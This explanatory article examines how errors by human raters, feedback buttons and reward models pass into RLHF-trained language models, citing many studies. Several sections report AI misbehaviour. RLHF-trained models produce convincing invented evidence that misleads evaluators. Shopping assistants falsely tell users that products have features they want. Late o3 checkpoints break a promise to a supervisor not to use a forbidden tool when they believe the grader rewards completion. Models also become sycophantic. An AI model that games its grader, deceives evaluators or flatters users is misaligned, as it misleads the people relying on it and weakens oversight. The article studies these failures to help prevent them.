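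When raters follow a company's instruction to put truth first, their labels measure how well each response meets the company's standard rather than what people prefer. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a company that wants truthful answers has good reason to give that instruction, and raters who follow it are doing their job well. But a mistake in the guidelines affects every rater who follows them. If the guidelines equate thoroughness with quality, attentive raters may reward length as reliably as hurried ones do.

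Written rules help only if people can apply them. In Beck and colleagues' experiment on emissions figures, the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen, but participants caught only 31% of the errors that required applying them, compared with 82% of errors such as swapped digits. Raters have to divide their attention between long guidelines and the responses, and when they are short of time, the parts that take the most thought are the easiest to neglect.

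Guidelines also determine which prompts raters judge. GlobalLogic's raters once had instructions to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as in coding or mathematics, according to Android Authority. TechTwisted's *Google Contractors Required to Rate Gemini AI Responses Beyond Their Expertise*, which retells a TechCrunch investigation, quotes the new rule: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." TechCrunch reported that raters were instead to judge the parts they understood and add a note about their lack of expertise. A non-specialist can reasonably judge whether a medical answer is clear, but if the company ignores the note, a favorable rating for clarity counts as approval of the whole answer, including a dosage the rater could not check.

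### Feedback from people nobody pays

Companies also learn from ordinary users, who can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer. These users have an advantage over paid raters because they asked the question, so they know what they wanted and may later find out whether the answer worked. But they receive no instructions, nobody checks their clicks, and most can ignore the button.

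People with strong reactions may be more likely to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and this self-selection can reverse a ranking even if every click is sincere. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest answer satisfies 80% of users and a flattering one satisfies 60%. Of the satisfied users, 2% click on the honest answer and 6% on the flattering one, because they enjoy the praise. Dissatisfied users click 3% of the time in both cases. The honest answer then gets 73% positive clicks and the flattering one 75%, although fewer people were satisfied with the flattering one. The flattering answer also gets more than twice as many thumbs-up.

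Public leaderboards such as Arena fall between feedback buttons and paid rating. Hiding the models' names keeps their reputations from swaying voters, but voters choose what to ask, when to vote and how much to read. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of voters give no weight to accuracy.

Leaderboards also give developers a reason to please these particular voters. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had optimised for conversation, which reached second place. The publicly released version later ranked far lower. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena before the Llama 4 launch. Testing many variants lets a developer benefit from luck. If 27 equally good models each receive a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points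 too high. As in the market models, the winner may be no better than its rivals.

The best-known failure of unpaid feedback involved an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

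OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes, so how much the clicks contributed is uncertain. The episode also does not prove that users were inattentive. Some may have read every word and enjoyed the praise, and a single pleasant answer can look harmless even if a month of such answers is not. Before the release, the standard evaluations and tests with a small number of users had looked good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results. It went ahead with the launch, a decision it later called wrong.

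## Suggested labels, AI critiques and raters who use chatbots

Better pay and clearer instructions can persuade raters to check more, but they don't make a long response quicker to check, as help from an AI model might. The rating software can suggest a label for the rater to confirm, or it can show a critique or fact check that points to evidence. A rater can also ask a chatbot for the answer without telling the company. All these kinds of help affect how closely raters read and can lead many raters to make the same mistakes.

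### Reviewing a suggested label

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 people. Most of them labelled excerpts from group conversations in New York about Covid vaccination, choosing from 20 themes such as the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts. A control group worked without help, and three other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels. One group saw them in a plain list, another saw them in a list that named AI as the source, and the third saw them already highlighted on the form.

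The suggestions did not save time. People spent 54 seconds on an excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how useful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension questions about as often as the control group did.

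The share of GPT-4's labels that a majority of the five annotators also chose rose from 40% without suggestions to between 81% and 87% with them. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance. When annotators saw the plain list, the number of excerpts labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19, which could change a researcher's conclusions about why people got vaccinated.

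The researchers then used the majority labels to grade GPT-4, with a score that is 1 if a model finds every correct label and adds no wrong ones. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

People may have noticed themes they would otherwise have missed, and there were no verified answers to rule this out. But when another group saw suggestions from a different model, Llama, Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The two models' labels differed considerably (GPT-4's labels matched Llama's with a score of only 0.62), so people seem to have followed whichever model they saw. They didn't work any faster, so a company can't rely on working speed to detect copying.

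Beck and colleagues' experiment on emissions figures did have correct answers. The screen attributed each figure to an AI, although the researchers had written them all. Participants spent as long on incorrect figures as on correct ones. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all incorrect made no difference to their later answers. Their general attitude to AI mattered more, as people who viewed it favourably accepted more incorrect figures.

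Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They accepted more wrong figures than the others, presumably because accepting took less effort. They also rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower. Rating software that asks for a reason only when a rater overrides the suggestion could therefore bias the labels toward the model's suggestions. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more accurate without them.

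*Skywork-Reward-V2* provides figures for actual preference labels, measured by how often they matched a set that the team had verified.

| Who chose the label | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A language model alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| A language model with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar examples retrieved for each pair | 93% | 84% |

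Combining people and models helped most on pairs where there was something to check. On subjective pairs, guidance without examples did almost no better than people alone. If people used similar tools to produce the verified labels, those labels could contain the same errors as the combined methods' labels, which would also bias the comparison in favour of the combined methods.

### Critiques and fact checks

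A critique should encourage a rater to read more carefully, because it shows where to look. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes mixed results from the early experiments. In 2022, reading arguments for opposing answers did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Later work on debate found a benefit only when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. In 2024, OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in code, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

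Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what an AI assistant should show raters. The raters judged whether single sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. The assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the verdicts agreed.

Over all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of several raters. The researchers used these 280 sentences to compare nine versions of the assistance with no assistance, giving each version to different raters. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters.

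| What raters saw | When the assistant's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no assistance |

Search results with quotations were the only version that significantly improved overall accuracy, from just under 70% to 73.3%. Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict caught more errors when it was right, but made more mistakes by following it when it was wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this danger as raters being "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation and always deferring to it.

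One version, which showed a full argument for each verdict, neither misled raters nor helped them. It was twice as long as the next longest version, and the researchers suspect that raters stopped reading it. Reading a critique takes attention, so a long one can worsen the shortage of attention it is meant to relieve.

The researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Unassisted accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer helped, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence, made raters significantly less accurate than no assistance. A company that tests an assistant on new raters may therefore overestimate how much it will help experienced ones.

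Experts also miss errors in AI judgments. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, planted errors in some of the judge's assessments and asked experts how much they agreed with each assessment. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. Yet they rarely adopted the errors. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the 312 cases with a planted error, and only 17% of those revisions, or about 11, went in the wrong direction. The experts had rated the videos before they saw the AI's assessments. This may have protected them, because a rater who sees a critique before forming an opinion has nothing to compare it with.

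### Chatbots that raters don't mention

A rater who secretly copies a chatbot's answer may not read the responses at all. Another might use a chatbot to look up an unfamiliar term and then judge carefully. The company sees only a click in either case, so it can't tell how closely the rater examined the responses.

Most of the evidence on chatbot use comes from writing tasks. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mainly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed chatbot use. The paper also cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text, and a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using them to answer open-ended questions. Nobody appears to have measured how often raters use chatbots when choosing between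 two responses.

The most common warning signs were unusually fast work and writing that looked AI-generated, each mentioned by 28 of the 44 researchers. A preference label contains no writing, so only speed would apply of these signs, and a rater can easily wait before clicking. Most of the 44 had expected the problem, and about three quarters of those had taken precautions, such as warnings or attention checks. A chatbot can pass many attention checks because it can follow their instructions.

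Researchers who were worried about chatbots were probably more likely to answer the survey, so the 44% may be too high. It could also be too low, because researchers can't report chatbot use they didn't notice. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

### Detecting copied labels without correct answers

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to find copied labels in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. Ordinary agreement is a poor test, because two people who copy the same chatbot agree with each other constantly. The method looks instead for agreement that a chatbot's answers can't explain:

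1. The company asks a language model to label the same pairs.
2. It groups the pairs by the model's answer.
3. Within each group, it calculates how often a rater's answer matches a colleague's answer to the same pair.
4. It subtracts how often the rater's answer matches the colleague's answer to a different pair in the group.

Suppose the model chose response A in 100 pairs. Careful raters choose A in 80 of them and B in the other 20, and for simplicity they always agree with each other. Two careful raters match 100% of the time on the same pair and 68% of the time on different pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), so each scores 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. A rater who copies the model always answers A, which matches a careful rater 80% of the time whether the pair is the same or different, so the copier scores 0. A rater who guesses at random also scores 0.

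Zhang and colleagues tested the method on several datasets, including MultiPref, by replacing some raters' labels with copied, random or repetitive ones. On MultiPref, when the copied labels came from GPT-4, the method ranked a real rater above a simulated cheater about 85% of the time on average. Four other methods did so 65–70% of the time, and did worse than chance in the worst tenth of simulations.

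These results depend on simulated cheats who followed simple habits. A rater who judges carefully and then mixes in the chatbot's answers selectively could defeat the method. The method also works best when the company uses the same model as the cheats, and the company may not know which model that is. As chatbots' judgments come closer to those of careful humans, honest raters will have less to agree on beyond the chatbot's answers, and their scores will fall toward zero too. The method would also reward raters for a shared preference for longer responses if the model didn't have that preference.

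### One adviser for a hundred raters

In Music Lab, listeners influenced each other through visible download counts. Raters who see suggestions from the same model are all influenced by it, even if they work in separate rooms and never see each other's votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, describes AI assistance as a new form of social influence, from an authoritative source "that many individuals consult privately".

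An AI assistant's bias is harder to detect than the effect of early luck in the song market. Luck favoured different songs in different worlds, but an assistant that tends to favour one kind of response will do so for every panel of raters. If a new panel repeated the work with the same assistant, it would reproduce the assistant's errors, and the agreement between the two panels would look like evidence that the labels were accurate.

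Suppose 100 raters judge each pair. Working alone, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They receive a suggestion that is right on 80% of pairs. Each rater has some probability of adopting it without checking, and otherwise judges alone. The table shows the results, with ties broken by a coin toss.

| Chance of adopting the suggestion | Accuracy of one rater | Equivalent number of independent raters | Majority right when the suggestion is wrong | Majority right overall |
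|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 20% | 72% | 24 | 89% | 98% |
| 50% | 75% | 4.5 | 0.1% | 80% |
| 100% | 80% | 1 | 0% | 80% |

The third column uses the formula from the earlier example of raters who share a workplace. If everyone adopts the suggestion, the correlation between raters' errors is 1, so the hundred votes are equivalent to one judgment, the model's, and asking a thousand people would add no information.

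Individual accuracy rises with each row, but the majority's accuracy falls. When the suggestion is wrong, only the raters who judge alone can vote for the better response, and 70% of them do. For the better response to win, raters who judge alone must make up more than five sevenths of the panel (0.5 / 0.7), so a wrong suggestion usually wins once raters adopt it more than about 29% of the time.

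Agreement gives the opposite impression because it rises as raters adopt more suggestions. Two raters agree on 58% of pairs when they work alone, about 70% when they adopt half the suggestions and 100% when they adopt all of them. A company that used agreement to measure quality would judge the labels perfect in the last case, although a fifth of them would be wrong. Beck and colleagues also warn that agreement can overstate quality when annotators have all seen the same suggestions.

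Giving raters different assistants would help less than one might expect, because the models make similar mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers answer 1,000 questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority verdict of 100 people as correct. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, which makes the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. The models' majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent judges with the same individual error patterns. In a test on preference pairs, nine votes were again worth about two.

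### When good advice outweighs shared errors

The example with 100 raters is biased against AI assistance because it assumes that unaided raters make independent errors, when real raters often miss the same things. In the earlier example of raters who always choose the longer response, even a huge panel is wrong on 30% of pairs. An assistant that is wrong on 20% would improve those labels even if every rater copied it and the hundred votes counted as only one judgment.

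He, Li and colleagues (2025) found such an improvement in *Tool and Trainer?*, where medical trainees with no experience in radiology judged whether 30 lung scans showed cancer. The AI assistant marked the suspicious area, listed its features and estimated the probability of cancer. It was right on 25 of the 30 scans. The researchers compared individual trainees with committees of three that decided by majority vote.

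| | Without AI | With AI while judging |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy of committees of three | 70.5% | 82.6% |
| Expected committee accuracy if errors were independent | 75.6% | 84.9% |

AI assistance made the committees more accurate and brought them closer to what independent voters would achieve. Without it, the trainees tended to misread the same scans, so the assistant had many shared errors to correct. The trainees rejected its verdict on two thirds of the cases it got wrong and less than a quarter of those it got right, so they didn't follow it blindly. Raters with more expertise might have fewer shared errors to correct, and the assistant made only five mistakes, which is too few to show what would happen with a worse one.

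For one rater, the condition under which advice helps follows from a formula in *Beyond AI advice* by Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026). Let p be the probability that the rater is right alone and q the probability that the AI is right, with independent errors. The rater accepts a share h of the AI's useful corrections and a share w of its harmful ones. Advice raises the rater's accuracy if

(1 − p) × q × h > p × (1 − q) × w

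The left side is the share of labels that the advice corrects, and the right side is the share it makes wrong. If raters can't tell good advice from bad, h equals w and the condition reduces to q > p, so the AI must be more accurate than the rater. Raters who can tell the difference can gain from an assistant less accurate than they are, as the raters who saw quotations did in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

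Assistance must meet a stricter condition to improve majority votes. Among pairs that many raters judge, it must correct more wrong majorities than it creates. In the example with independent errors, the unaided majority was almost never wrong, so assistance had almost nothing to correct but could still introduce errors. In the example of raters who follow length, the unaided majority was wrong on 30% of pairs, which assistance could correct. To find out which example is closer to reality, a company would have to randomly assign raters to work with or without the assistant on pairs with verified answers, then compare both the majorities and the individual labels.

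When each pair gets only one label, there is no majority vote, so the condition for a single rater determines how many labels are right. But the assistant's preferences can still shift thousands of labels in the same direction.

Berger and colleagues recommend having a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. The method beat giving people AI advice on all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points on average. People who received advice adopted only 34% of the AI's correct answers that contradicted their own, whereas the second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, agreed with it in 71% of the cases where it was right.

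Jain and colleagues combined separate judgments in another way, using the AI's verdict when it was confident and the human raters' majority vote otherwise. This raised accuracy from the AI's 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters could see quotations. Part of the last gain probably came from practice, because many of those raters may have taken part before, and the same method later reached 90.3% with experienced raters who had no assistance. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so all three combined results may be slightly higher than they would be on new sentences.

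Neither method guarantees independent errors. In the simulations by Berger and colleagues, the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. The second person also has to be paid, and was needed in 22% to 49% of cases across the ten datasets.

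## How reward models and training pass on or enlarge rater errors

When each pair has only one label, there are no other raters' labels to correct a mistake. Errors can still cancel out when the reward model is trained, because it learns from thousands of different pairs. Training the language model then pushes it toward responses that the reward model scores highly, which can turn a slight preference in the labels into a strong tendency in the language model's responses.

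### Pooling labels from different prompts

A reward model learns features that predict the recorded choices across many prompts, such as whether a response answers the question, rather than storing a separate judgment for each pair. Suppose one tired rater picks the wrong response about beef patties and another picks the wrong one about tax returns. If the two errors have nothing in common, no feature predicts them, and many such errors largely cancel out.

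Pooling labels also makes it easier for a reward model to learn habits that raters share. Among 100 pairs of equally good responses, a 53–47 split in favour of the longer ones could easily be chance, since the typical random error is 5 percentage points. With 10,000 pairs, the typical error is half a point, so the same split is very unlikely to be chance. A reward model will then predict the labels better if it gives a small bonus for length, and it will apply that bonus to every response it scores.

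Reward models can rely on a cue more than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 39% of their rewritten pairs. The models may have learned to reward structure itself because structured responses usually won in ordinary training data.

### How much random error a reward model tolerates

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models of two sizes on Anthropic's data after swapping the labels on a random share of pairs. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving at 16% wrong labels in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one.

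Accuracy does not measure this loss because it depends only on which response scores higher. If 20% of labels are swapped at random, a pair whose labels would have split 80–20 splits 68–32 instead, so the gap narrows but the order stays the same.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar tolerance for label noise in a larger model trained on HelpSteer2. The model's accuracy on a standard test was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them replaced at random and 75.7% with half replaced. Replacing half the labels at random leaves the other half informative, whereas swapping half of them, as Wu did in the most extreme condition, leaves nothing to learn. In both studies, the original labels already contained an unknown number of errors before noise was added.

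The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the smaller model changed its preference on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when the swaps affected the clearest pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that real disagreement is also concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which is a systematic error. Raters who guessed on close pairs would do less damage.

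Label noise can also tie a reward model's scores more closely to a surface cue such as length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped. Swapping half the labels left no usable information about quality in them, and the reward model ranked responses partly by length.

Written reasons may not help developers find bad labels, because a rater who gives a plausible explanation may not have chosen carefully. Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to justify their choices, and sometimes showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The raters didn't object in 91% of 200 such cases, and many defended the response they had rejected. The software had already recorded their original choices, so the swaps didn't affect the labels.

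### How training makes a cue more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when training fully maximises reward while paying the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The result is

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(k × score)

where k is the optimisation pressure (β in their paper). It is the inverse of the penalty's weight, so a weight of 0.125 gives a pressure of 8.

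Suppose a language model can answer a prompt in a long or a short style, the two are equally good, and it initially uses the long style 20% of the time. If the reward model has learned exactly how often raters prefer each style, the formula gives the following shares of long responses after training.

| Optimisation pressure (k) | Raters prefer the long style 53–47 | Raters prefer the long style 62–38 |
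|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 22% | 29% |
| 4 | 29% | 64% |
| 8 | 40% | 93% |
| 16 | 63% | nearly 100% |

RLHF works because the same mechanism makes good responses more common when the labels favour quality, but the mechanism does harm when the labels favour the worse response. In the earlier example, where 30% of judgments were attentive, the better response got only 45% of the votes. At a pressure of 8, a model that initially wrote both kinds of response equally often would end up writing the worse kind 83% of the time.

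Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, but the effect can be large. When Horter and colleagues trained a model on their simulated biased labels without adjusting for the bias, its share of correct answers fell from 42.4% to 1.8%, even though a quarter of the labels favoured the correct answer. When the labels were evenly divided, the share was 47.9%.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding that RLHF "dramatically amplifies" a slight preference for longer responses already in the data. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* cites research that attributes much of the measured gain from training on preferences to longer responses.

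### A feedback loop without a crowd

RLHF training creates a feedback loop by changing what the language model writes. When raters prefer responses with a certain cue, that cue becomes more common in new responses, even if no rater learns how others voted. Cumulative advantage in markets is also a feedback loop, but it works by changing what people see.

Luck matters less in this loop than in Music Lab, because retraining on the same labels, or on new labels from raters with the same habit, should favour the same cue again.

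Training can keep reinforcing a bias toward long responses if developers use the trained model's responses for the next round of comparisons. Once almost every response is long, raters can rarely choose a short one, so their labels provide little evidence of whether they would prefer it. Developers can avoid this by including short responses in the comparisons.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise work by Gao and colleagues on over-optimisation, in which further training against an imperfect reward model lowers true performance. At first, higher scores usually go with better responses. As training continues, it increasingly favours responses that score well because of the reward model's mistakes. If those mistakes are random, selecting by score still improves quality, but more slowly than it could. Quality falls when the reward model overscores features that make responses worse, such as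 padding.

A reward model's own scores don't show whether label errors have damaged it. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used reward models trained on corrupted labels to pick the best, a simple search method called best-of-N. The winning scores rose with the number of candidates, even for the reward model trained with half its labels swapped. But that model's picks scored no better than random ones under the reward model trained on the original labels.

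### When training increases agreement with the user

Shapira and colleagues use their formula to examine when RLHF makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation pressure, this happens if agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones.

Under strong pressure, the highest scores matter most. Suppose all correcting responses score 0, a tenth of agreeing responses score 3 and the rest score −0.5. Agreeing responses average −0.15, so weak pressure makes them rarer. But a pressure of 2 multiplies the odds of agreement by about 41, because training strongly favours the few agreeing responses that score 3.

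The average score gap comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters' choices, the gap has the same sign as the average of

ln(P(agreeing response chosen) / P(correcting response chosen))

over pairs with one response of each kind. Averaging in this way gives lopsided votes extra weight. Say raters favour agreement 55–45 in nine pairs out of ten but reject it 95–5 in the tenth, where the error is glaring. The average is −0.11, so weak pressure reduces agreement, even though raters favoured it in most pairs.

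Attention can decide the outcome in this example. If hurried raters partly missed the glaring error and rejected agreement only 70–30, the average would be +0.10 and training would increase agreement. Attentive raters could also cause such an increase. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer replies that seem supportive or match their own beliefs. They expect the problem to be worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, but they have not tested this.

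One study measured how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, a language model was told to write 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts. On these prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several responses increased agreement as the number of candidates grew, while on the others it reduced agreement.

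They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of every response that endorses a false belief. Developers would need a reliable way to detect such responses, but agreement is often implicit, for example when a response mentions only the evidence on the user's side. Training can also exploit a detector's mistakes, just as it exploits a reward model's.

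### Evaluators with three minutes and a long story

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of whether RLHF exploits people who are short of time. The researchers trained two small models and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after training.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgments.

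| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

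The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories and slightly more time than before on the programs, so they had not become lazier, but the errors had become harder to spot. Arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Some wrong programs passed all the tests the evaluators wrote.

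Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog of ICLR, the conference that published the study. During training, the software cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered. The reward model didn't receive the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it.

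With the full stories and a newer model, training with the Arena-based reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original setup, accuracy had stayed at around 50%. With the newer model and the shortened stories, it hardly rose above chance, so access to the full text accounted for much of the improvement.

The correction is itself limited, because Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three setups and did not rerun the human evaluations. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original study shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF. Evaluators in that study did approve more wrong answers from the trained models, so it still shows how easily training can produce arguments that fool people with little time, though not that this happens when the reward model can see the evidence. Wen and colleagues replied that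 the missing information was meant to reflect realistic human evaluation. A rater who never opens the source similarly judges answers without seeing the evidence.

Sometimes people can't check an answer however closely they read it. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants trained to maximise users' immediate satisfaction. Users could see a product's price but had to ask the assistant about its features. When the assistant didn't know whether the cheapest product had the feature a user wanted, it said yes 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% after. When it had information that the product lacked the feature, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. More attention would not have helped these users, but collecting feedback after they had used the product might have.

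### Learning what the grader rewards

In the examples so far, training has favoured particular features, such as length or agreement. A language model could also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and then doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this strategy reward-seeking and tested for it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI.

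When a grader rewards what the developers want, it is hard to tell whether a model is following the grader or the developers. To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other, these preferences were swapped. If the model followed the grader, the two copies would behave differently in a predictable direction.

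They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, but the task turned out to require it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
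| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty thus depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. On coding tasks, too, the tendency to side with the grader over users and developers generally rose during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' own summary, gives a smaller example in which a user asked for an odd number but stray text suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. A late version of the model answered 4.

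The graders in this research were automatic, so it doesn't show that models learn to exploit tired people. But if a reward-seeking model learned that its graders rarely checked citations, it could exploit that weakness on a new kind of task without having been rewarded for it there. Better labels wouldn't necessarily stop a model from seeking reward, because a reward-seeking model and an honest one give the same answers and earn the same reward when the grader is right.

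### Giving doubtful labels less weight

Developers can try to stop these errors from entering the reward model by giving unreliable labels less influence. Horter and colleagues turn a language model's estimate of the probability of bias, D, into each label's assumed rationality, β:

β = 1 / (1 + e^−(s × (θ − D)))

where θ (theta) is the level of suspicion at which β drops to one half, and s controls how sharply it drops. With a θ of 0.5 and an s of 10, for example, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% probability gets 0.05.

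When three quarters of the labels were biased, this adjustment raised the share of correct answers after training from 1.8% to 67.6%. Giving every label the same lower β hardly helped, because it reduced the influence of good and bad labels alike. The improvement depended on whether the language model could detect the bias. The share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the model identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types on which its accuracy was close to chance.

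In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) weight labels without trying to identify the bias. Their method trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. At each step, it makes a small, deliberately harmful change to the model and measures how much the preference for each chosen response weakens. It gives less weight to the labels whose preferences weaken the most.

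One study compared swapping preference labels at random with swapping them according to length, so that shorter responses looked better. Once at least 20% of labels were swapped according to length, an existing method for noisy labels did worse than ordinary training, while the study's own method declined gradually. But preferred responses in Anthropic's data tend to be longer, so the swapped labels conflicted with many of the others. A preference for length that most raters share would create less conflict, and the study's method might treat it as reliable.

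### Controlling for length

If developers already know about a cue such as length, they can balance the training data so that long and short responses win equally often, or subtract the estimated effect of length from the score. But a correction that treats length purely as a bias also removes the part of its effect that reflects quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a comparison by Bu and colleagues in which two such corrections made scores depend less on length but also lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where people had good reason to want a longer response, the failure rate more than doubled.

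*Reward Bias Substitution* mainly argues that correcting one bias redirects optimisation pressure toward the remaining ones. If longer answers no longer score better, training may produce more lists or more praise for the user. According to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, developers have in practice found and corrected such features one at a time.

### Automatic checks

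The automatic checks that replace raters in mathematics and code also make mistakes. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on these mistakes, training should still work when they are random, as long as the check accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. Training should be slower the closer the two shares are, and it should make the model worse if the check accepts a larger share of wrong answers. A check that gives the wrong verdict 30% of the time accepts 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so training should still work.

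Experiments don't consistently follow the rule. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with perfect rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

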